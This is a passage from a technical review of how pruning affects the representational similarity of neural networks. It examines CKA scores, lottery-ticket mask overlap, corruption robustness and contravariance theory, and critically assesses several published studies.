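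The claim about a narrow region also needs a comparison with random weight changes of the same size. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) made a related comparison using retrained networks. The barrier between a dense network and its first sparse version was small, though not zero. It was much larger when the dense network's early weights were moved as far as pruning had moved them, but in a random direction, and the network was trained again. Retraining also gives both endpoints similar accuracy, which makes a barrier between them much easier to interpret than one between a working network and a failed one.

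### Pruned networks on unfamiliar images

A pruned network that keeps its full accuracy and strongly resembles its original may still have lost something that ordinary test images do not show. In 2021, *Lost in Pruning* examined this in networks that were repeatedly pruned and retrained. One experiment kept only the 10% of pixels in each of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images that mattered most to a ResNet-20's prediction. Pruned versions of that network still made confident predictions from those pixels, but a separately trained network did not. The resemblance disappeared at 98% sparsity, by which point the pruned network had also lost accuracy.

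The same study then asked how far each network could be pruned before its accuracy fell more than half a percentage point below the original's on the same images. It repeated the measurement on images with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. The results for magnitude pruning were:

| Network | Training data | Highest sparsity, ordinary images | Highest sparsity, corrupted images |
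|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, a wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 appeared to tolerate equal amounts of pruning when tested on ordinary images, but VGG16 tolerated far less than WRN16-8 on corrupted ones. For some kinds of noise, almost any pruning of ResNet-20 reduced accuracy. Adding corrupted images to the retraining data restored much of the lost tolerance for pruning, though not for every corruption missing from that data.

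Small weights that seem surplus on clean photographs may support the network's behaviour on noisy ones, and a self-similarity score computed on clean photographs would not detect the effect of removing them. Measuring self-similarity on corrupted copies of the same images would test this with very little extra work.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the number of answers that change after compression depends on how many were only narrowly favored over an alternative before it. The same would apply to image classifiers, which is another reason two networks with equal self-similarity could lose very different amounts of accuracy.

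### Language models that keep their geometry but lose the task

Two studies from 2026 found that pruned language models that had stopped working were still highly similar to their originals. Both studies mainly removed whole layers, so their results do not directly apply to deleting small weights.

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* removed half of the layers from Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B. CKA stayed high while accuracy collapsed, but the result changed when the comparison used only the token that carries the model's answer. For Llama3-8B on a set of science questions, the last of the 16 remaining layers was most similar to layer 24 of the original with averaged activations, but to layer 9 with the answer token alone. Averaging had concealed that the pruned model never got as far as forming an answer.

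Its CKA scores come from 500 questions, few compared with the thousands of units in a layer, so ordinary CKA may overstate the similarity. High similarity at the answer token also doesn't guarantee good accuracy. On a test of everyday reasoning, the pruned Llama2-7B's representation of that token stayed similar to the original's, but its accuracy was at the level of guessing. The original had also been very poor at this test, so the pruned network could closely resemble it without having the ability.

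He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found that the damage depends on the task. They removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers (the fully connected parts of a transformer) from Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Average score | Original | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
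| Tasks that require generating text | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

They traced the difference in another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing one layer barely changed the direction of the hidden activations in most of the network, or of the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. But it could greatly change the resulting probabilities. For example, if two tokens have logits of 10 and 9, the first gets 73% of the probability. Swapping the two logits makes the second token the likelier one. The logit vectors before and after the swap have a cosine similarity of 0.994, but the probability vectors have a similarity of only 0.65. When the model generates text, it then continues from a different word, so errors accumulate.

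Most of these similarity scores come from removing only one layer, so they leave out damage that builds up across layers. When He and colleagues removed eight attention layers together, similarity was much higher for the first generated token than for later ones. They also deleted half of the individual weights with Wanda and another method, SparseGPT. Generation again suffered more than multiple choice, so the difference between tasks is not specific to removing layers.

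In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used sparse autoencoders to identify features in language models before and after pruning individual weights, including by magnitude. How well a feature's geometry survived did not predict how much that feature mattered to the model's behaviour. Rare features survived better than common ones, a difference that a single score for a whole layer could easily hide.

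Some pruning damage may not lower CKA. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Sumanathilaka, 2026) describes two ways in which removing larger components can break a circuit, a group of parts that together produce a behaviour. The circuit may stop contributing, or its effect may be inverted. If an inversion only reversed the sign of every activation in a layer, CKA with the original would be exactly 1.

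### What a high self-similarity score establishes

A pruned network's similarity to its original is somewhat useful as a guide to pruning. *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) repeatedly chose the smaller network whose representation was closest to the original's by CKA, then fine-tuned it. This allowed more pruning without loss of accuracy than choosing at random. But the method used CKA only to rank candidates, any of which would have been fine-tuned if chosen.

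Similarity between layers can fail even to rank them by how safely they can be removed. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, used CKA between the layers of unpruned language models to predict which blocks of layers they could safely remove. The method worked fairly well for the Pythia family. In Amber-7B, however, removing the pair of layers predicted to be safest raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the pair predicted to be riskiest raised it only to 26.9.

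For the pruning test, the useful question is how far self-similarity limits the similarity between two pruned networks. Because CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables, the triangle inequality gives an exact answer. Let θ₀ be the angle between the two originals, and θ_A and θ_B the angles between each original and its pruned version. The angle between the two pruned networks must then lie between θ₀ − θ_A − θ_B and θ₀ + θ_A + θ_B, and CKA further confines it to the range from 0 to 90 degrees. For two originals with a CKA of 0.60, this gives:

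| Self-similarity of both networks | Lowest possible cross-model CKA | Highest possible cross-model CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 |

With a self-similarity of 0.999, pruning can change the similarity between two networks only slightly. A self-similarity of 0.95 barely limits that change, and 0.80, roughly the level that Sirikova and Chan report for 40% sparsity, doesn't limit it at all. A pruned network can therefore score as highly similar to its original while its similarity to another pruned network rises or falls by almost any amount.

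## Published results: pruned networks against each other

The most direct published test of similarity between two pruned networks is Sirikova and Chan's. They report four results that bear on it:

- Before pruning, similarity followed architecture. Six transformer-based models formed a tight cluster and the convolutional networks a looser one. Pairs that crossed the divide were less similar.
- Across 21 pairs of models, similarity before pruning had a correlation of 0.882 with "robustness under sparsity".
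- For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, similarity often held steady or rose slightly at moderate sparsity, then declined.
- For ResNet-18 and the small transformer ViT-Tiny, similarity often went down and up. It could drop at first and rise again at extreme sparsity.

They interpret the ResNet curve to mean that pruning removes what is specific to each training run and exposes a shared core. They suggest that the late rise for ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny happens because pruning reduces both models to a few generic features. They also take the correlation to mean that pairs that start out more similar share a more robust core.

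They plot the clusters and the correlation. They describe the two cross-model curves, which are the actual pruning test, only in words and give no similarity scores, sparsity levels or accuracies.

### Clusters before pruning

The clusters are the best documented of the four results because they appear with both CKA and Procrustes. But the models differ in more than architecture. ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny have the same design, and both learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The image encoder in LLaVA is a version of CLIP, another model in the cluster. The convolutional networks included some trained on CIFAR-10 and some with random weights, which could explain why their cluster was looser.

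Architecture may still be the main cause. CLIP also has a version with a ResNet image encoder, so a researcher could check whether that version is closer to the other ResNets or to the transformer version of CLIP.

### A correlation that needs no shared core

Sirikova and Chan do not define robustness, and the meaning of the correlation depends on the definition. Suppose no pair has a robust core and every pair follows the product rule, so that the similarity between two pruned networks is their original similarity times their two self-similarities. Let the original similarities have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Let the product of the self-similarities, averaged over the sparsity levels, have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and let it be unrelated to the original similarity. The expected correlations are then:

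| Definition of robustness | Expected correlation with similarity before pruning |
|---|---|
| Average similarity over all sparsity levels | 0.93 |
| Share of the original similarity that remains | 0 |
| Size of the drop in similarity, with a smaller drop counting as more robust | −0.74 |

Under the first definition, we would expect a correlation of roughly 0.882 even without any robust core, because the robustness score includes the original similarity. The same correlation would be striking under either of the other definitions.

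The clusters could also produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose the seven models behind the 21 pairs were two convolutional networks and five transformers, giving 11 pairs within a family and 10 across families. If the within-family pairs averaged 0.8 on both quantities and the cross-family pairs averaged 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation within either group, the overall correlation would be 0.86. Calculating the correlation separately within each group would show whether the two quantities are related apart from the clustering.

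The reported p-value, below 0.0001, is too small for a sample of seven models. A suitable test shuffles the model names in one of the two tables and recalculates the correlation. Seven names can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the lowest p-value this test can give is about 0.0002. The correlation might well be significant under this test, but its p-value would be based on seven models instead of 21 separate observations.

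The counts of exceptions are also inconsistent. Sirikova and Chan report that CKA and Procrustes disagreed by more than 0.15 for 4 of the 21 pairs, but also that "all other 20 pairs" followed the standard pattern. Four exceptions would leave 17. Perhaps the 20 comes from a different classification, in which only one pair's robustness didn't match its original similarity. They don't identify that pair, which would be the most interesting one in the study.

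### Which pair produced the ResNet curve?

Sirikova and Chan present ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 as an example of two models with the same architecture. They report that blending the two networks' weights lowered accuracy only slightly midway between the two. This can't be right for that pair, because ResNet-50 has more layers and differently shaped weight matrices, so most of its weights have no counterpart in ResNet-18 to blend with.

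The blending result may come from another pair, such as two ResNet-18s. Even then, the result would be surprising if the two networks had been trained separately. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) blended two separately trained VGG-16s, and the error rate rose by around 70 percentage points. It rose by only 3 to 8 points when they first reordered the units of one network to match the other. Sirikova and Chan do not mention any reordering.

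If the blending result comes from a different pair of networks, the pruning curve described beside it may too. This matters because testing whether pruning removes what is specific to a training run requires two networks that differ only in their seed.

For models with different architectures, such as ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, Sirikova and Chan compare predictions instead of blending weights. They average each model's predicted probabilities over all the images and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two averages, which is 0 when the averages are identical. However, two models can have identical averages and disagree about every image. For example, given 100 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, one model could label every image correctly and the other could label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, both with full confidence. Both models would average 50% cat and 50% dog, so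 the divergence would be 0. Calculating the divergence for each image and then averaging would give 1 bit, the maximum.

The clusters therefore remain a valid description of the unpruned models, though their cause is uncertain. The correlation shows at most that pairs that are highly similar before pruning tend to remain so afterwards. A shared core is a reasonable but untested explanation for the ResNet curve. The late rise for ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny is the weakest of the four results. Accuracy fell steeply under pruning in the same study, especially for the vision transformers, so the networks had probably stopped working at extreme sparsity. Two failed networks can become more alike simply because both still respond to brightness.

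### Winning tickets that drifted apart

Earlier researchers compared pruned networks with each other to find out whether training always leads to the same sparse network. A winning ticket is a small part of a network that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the weights it had at or near the start of the original training. Its mask shows which weights survived pruning.

In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) searched for winning tickets in two small convolutional networks, one for pictures of clothing and one for CIFAR-10, and in a small ResNet-18. For each network, they chose five sets of starting weights and ran the search five times from each set, shuffling the training data differently each time. The masks from different runs overlapped about as much as random masks would, even when the runs started from identical weights.

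Grosse and Backes also compared the outputs of the tickets using CKA and a plain distance. Similarity stayed roughly level through the early rounds of pruning and fell in the later ones, much as accuracy did. This does not support the idea that pruning makes networks more alike, but it is not strong evidence against it either, because they compared outputs instead of hidden layers and retrained after every round. Since accuracy fell too, the drop in similarity may also just mean that both networks were getting worse.

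Unexpectedly, tickets from the same starting weights had slightly less similar outputs than tickets from different starting weights. The difference was small, but it suggests that the networks' similarities came more from the task and data than from the starting weights.

### Why mask overlap is hard to interpret

Paganini and Forde (2020), in *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets*, gave copies of the same untrained network different image-classification tasks and compared the resulting masks. The overlap shrank as sparsity rose, but at about 99% sparsity the masks still shared 6% to 10% of their surviving weights. They describe these weights as a shared backbone.

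Some shrinkage in overlap is unavoidable. On average, two random masks that each keep half of the weights share half of the weights they keep, while two that each keep 1% share only 1% of them. An overlap of 6% to 10% looks large against that baseline.

However, this baseline is too low for a network pruned with a global threshold, which usually leaves small layers much denser than large ones. Suppose small layers hold 1% of a network's weights and keep 30% of them, while the other layers keep 0.7%, for an overall sparsity of 99%. Even if each layer's surviving weights are random, two masks share about 10% of the weights they keep, almost all of them in the small layers. The shared backbone could therefore consist largely of lightly pruned layers. A comparison with random masks that have the same sparsity in every layer would show whether it does.

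Paganini and Forde got better evidence from a further experiment. They lightly pruned five copies of a network, each on a different task, and kept only the weights that survived in all five. After retraining, this common subnetwork did about as well as ordinary tickets of similar sparsity. But all five copies began with the same weights, so we can't infer from this result what separately initialized networks have in common.

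For those networks, raw mask overlap has a more basic problem. The order of the units is arbitrary, so two networks could have exactly the same sparse structure and still have masks that overlap only by chance. Grosse and Backes considered this possibility and ruled it out because no two tickets gave identical outputs. Different outputs rule out exact copies, but not networks that would be nearly the same after reordering their units.

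### Masks after matching the units

Sharma and colleagues tested for this kind of approximate match. They trained two VGG-16s from different starting weights, found the reordering that best matched the units of one to the units of the other, and then pruned both networks over many rounds with retraining. At each stage, blending the two pruned networks raised the error much less with the reordering found before pruning than with no reordering. That reordering also worked better than one calculated from the pruned weights.

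When the units were reordered, the second network could also train to full accuracy with the first network's mask, even with only about 7% of the weights left. Without reordering, it fell short at every sparsity level. This is the best evidence so far that two networks share something that survives heavy pruning, but it concerns the arrangement of connections rather than the geometry of activations, and it relies on retraining.

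In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues pruned the networks, calculated the reordering from the remaining weights without retraining, and applied it to the trained networks. Pruning the smallest weights did not affect how well the reordering worked, but pruning random weights made it worse. The large weights are therefore enough to match the units of one network to those of the other.

The method partly guarantees this apparent robust core. The matching minimizes the total squared distance between the two sets of weights, so small weights have little influence on it, regardless of their role in the network. Random pruning also removes far more of the total squared weight than pruning the smallest weights to the same sparsity.

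Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, extended the work on transferring masks. Reordering helped with several networks and datasets, but on ImageNet the transferred masks still performed clearly worse than the originals, possibly because the reordering was less accurate there. The researchers also measured how often sparse networks gave different answers to the same image, training five networks at 90% sparsity for each row of the table.

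| Sparse networks compared | Disagreement, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, wider ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each trained and pruned separately | 9.3% | 25.9% |
| Same mask and same starting weights | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Mask from another network, with units reordered | 10.7% | 27.8% |
| Mask from another network, without reordering | 11.3% | 29.0% |

Networks that received a reordered mask disagreed slightly more often than networks pruned separately, perhaps because they were also less accurate. Only networks that shared both a mask and starting weights gave very similar answers. Mask overlap is therefore a poor substitute for comparing how two pruned networks behave.

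Two studies from 2026 found low overlap between sparse networks at a finer level, although neither repeated the pruning test. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) compared very small networks with the same width and number of active weights, one with a random mask and the other with a winning ticket's mask. Of the feature codes that appeared in either network, only 10.5% appeared in both. A code counted as shared only if it was in the same row of both weight matrices, so the comparison may have missed codes that the networks had learned in different units.

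Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that predict steps in mathematical proofs. They compared an ordinary transformer with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero, and looked for the components each needed for its predictions. Overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. Overlap between attention heads was high when they broke tied scores with a fixed rule, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Breaking ties the same way in both networks can create agreement between them, as it can in nearest-neighbour lists.

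### Pruning and human perception

Pruning a network does not change how people respond to images, so human responses can serve as a fixed reference point. If pruning removes a network's peculiarities and keeps what any good visual system would learn, the pruned network might respond more like a person.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested a version of this idea with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. They removed 20% of the weights in each round, retrained at the original learning rates, and continued until almost no weights were left. They measured human alignment by accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, such as silhouettes and pictures with false colours, which people recognise almost perfectly.

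Accuracy on these images generally fell as sparsity rose. The smaller models, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/32, lost less accuracy at high sparsity than ResNet-50 and SwinV2 did. Pruned networks also did better than expected at isolated "sweet spots", which for ResNet-18 on silhouettes came after rounds 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14.

The sweet spots are weak evidence of a real benefit. Four models, 17 image sets and at least 14 rounds give more than 900 measurements, and retraining adds some randomness to each. An effect of sparsity should also persist over neighbouring rounds, rather than appear after rounds 8, 10 and 12 but not after 9 and 11. Repeating the procedure from several seeds would show which sweet spots recur.

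High accuracy on silhouettes also doesn't mean that a network represents them as people do. A closer equivalent of the pruning test would be to have people judge how similar pairs of images look, then compare their answers with the network's similarity table at each sparsity level. Only the network would change, as when a pruned network is compared with an unpruned one. Cassano and colleagues did not measure this kind of similarity, so the overall decline they found is only indirect evidence against a human-like core.

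### Why hard tasks might make networks agree

The contravariance principle gives a theoretical reason to expect some pruned networks to become more alike. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so any two solutions should resemble each other more. Cao and Yamins proposed the principle informally in 2024, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized a version of it as theorems in *Contravariance Theory*.

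They distinguish two degrees of agreement. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's layer into the other's. In strong alignment, each unit in one network corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. Strong alignment is normally much harder to achieve, but their first theorem shows that weak alignment at two consecutive layers can imply it.

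A ReLU puts a bend in a unit's response at the point where its input crosses zero. Suppose the input to both networks is a number x between −1 and 2. A unit in network A receives x, and a unit in network B receives x − 1. Before the ReLU, the two differ only by a constant, so they are weakly aligned. After it, A's response bends at x = 0 and B's bends at x = 1. Scaling a response or adding a constant to it doesn't move its bend to a different value of x. For the networks to remain weakly aligned at the next layer, their bends must be at the same values of x, which requires matching units.

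This argument covers only "used" units. A unit is used if some inputs fall on each side of its bend and the next layer responds to it. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by m, the smallest number of used units a layer needs to solve it to a given accuracy. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must have counterparts in the other network. For example, if a layer has 500 units and the task requires at least 400 of them, at least 80% must have counterparts.

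A second group of theorems begins with the outputs alone. If two networks have matching outputs, the layer before must match as well, then the one before that, and so on towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It requires several conditions:

- Both networks are minimal, meaning that the units in each layer compute distinct functions, with no duplicates or units that cancel each other.
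- The outputs match, at least up to a linear map.
- The weights avoid certain exceptional combinations. Weights chosen at random would avoid them with probability 1, but training does not choose weights at random.

Real outputs never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version. Let e be the size of the mismatch at the output, and L the largest factor by which a mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before it. If k layers separate the output from a layer with d units, the share of units that match to an accuracy of θ is at least

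1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

The guarantee can be very weak in a deep network. With L = 2, ten layers, 512 units and θ = 0.9, the bound is positive only if e is below about 0.002. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for real networks, so the true limit on e could be looser or tighter. But the separately pruned networks that Adnan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 disagreed on 9.3% of images, which suggests that their outputs were not nearly identical.

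Huang and colleagues, cited by Yamins and Nayebi, found some experimental support for the general idea in recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. Harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar, even as their weights became more different. If the same is true of image classifiers, two networks could have low mask overlap and still have very similar representations.

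### The same function with a different geometry

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, reach a less optimistic conclusion. They studied XOR, a task in which a network must output 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Networks with only two hidden units learned six different solutions, which fell into two families. The similarity tables of the two families were almost uncorrelated.

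Two simple networks show how this can happen. Each has two ReLU units in its hidden layer.

| Inputs | Correct output | Network 1: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Network 2: ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Network 1 adds its two activations to get the answer. Network 2 subtracts twice its second activation from its first. Both compute XOR correctly on every input, but network 1 represents the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) identically, while network 2 places them furthest apart. The CKA between the two networks is only 0.04. This shows that having very few units is not enough to make two networks represent inputs the same way, but XOR is an easy task, so the result doesn't refute a theory about hard ones.

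Theiss and colleagues prove that a network's similarity table can change while its function stays the same, for example when it gains units that don't affect the output. Adding units widens the range of similarity scores possible for one function, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. They conclude that contravariance need not hold for overparameterized networks without some further constraint. If networks grow as their tasks get harder, the number of possible solutions need not shrink.

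A preference for small weights is one constraint that helps. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, all networks that compute the same function with the smallest possible total squared weight have the same similarity table, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, pushes networks toward this minimum but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

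Magnitude pruning is a less reliable way to remove what doesn't affect the output. If a unit has large incoming weights and small outgoing ones, pruning deletes the outgoing weights first. The unit can then no longer affect the output, but it stays active and still counts in its own layer's CKA. Researchers who want to compare only what the network uses should therefore exclude units with no remaining outgoing weights, and report the similarity with and without them.

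### What the theory predicts for pruned networks

Contravariance theory predicts that if pruning removes duplicate and unused units while both networks still solve a hard task, the remaining units will match more closely as the networks approach the minimum size. Private structure would disappear because the networks have no room for it. This resembles capacity-forced convergence, but contravariance theory predicts that individual units will match, as well as broad categories.

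However, the prediction depends on the number of units, and magnitude pruning removes weights. Yamins and Nayebi stress that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in a layer. A network can also lose 90% of its weights without losing any units, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect more agreement than before. The relevant quantity is the number of used units that remain in each layer, which pruning studies rarely report.

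CKA is also not the best measure for this prediction, because duplicate or rescaled units can lower it even when every unit has a match. A direct test would match the units of the two networks one to one and record how well each pair correlates, or fit a linear map between the layers. In a transformer, Yamins and Nayebi expect attention heads to match, as well as individual units inside the fully connected parts of each block. They expect only weak alignment in the residual stream, the running total passed from block to block.

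The theorems apply to networks that solve the task to a given accuracy, so they stop applying to a network pruned in one step, without retraining, once its accuracy falls below that level. Tolerating more error cannot increase the number of units the task requires or the share of units that must match, and chance accuracy requires no particular units. The theorems therefore cannot explain a rise in similarity after accuracy has fallen to chance, such as the one Sirikova and Chan suggest for ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny at extreme sparsity.

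Networks pruned gradually with retraining are closer to what the theory describes, because they can stay accurate until little is left. Removing whole units instead of single weights would bring them closer still. Yamins and Nayebi name pruning curves among the experiments needed to estimate how many units real tasks require. They expect tasks to require a moderate or high share of the units in modern networks, but they have not measured it. A researcher could prune several pairs of networks this way and record both the number of used units and how well the networks in each pair match. The theory would gain support if the match improved as the networks approached the smallest size that still solved the task, and if it improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones.
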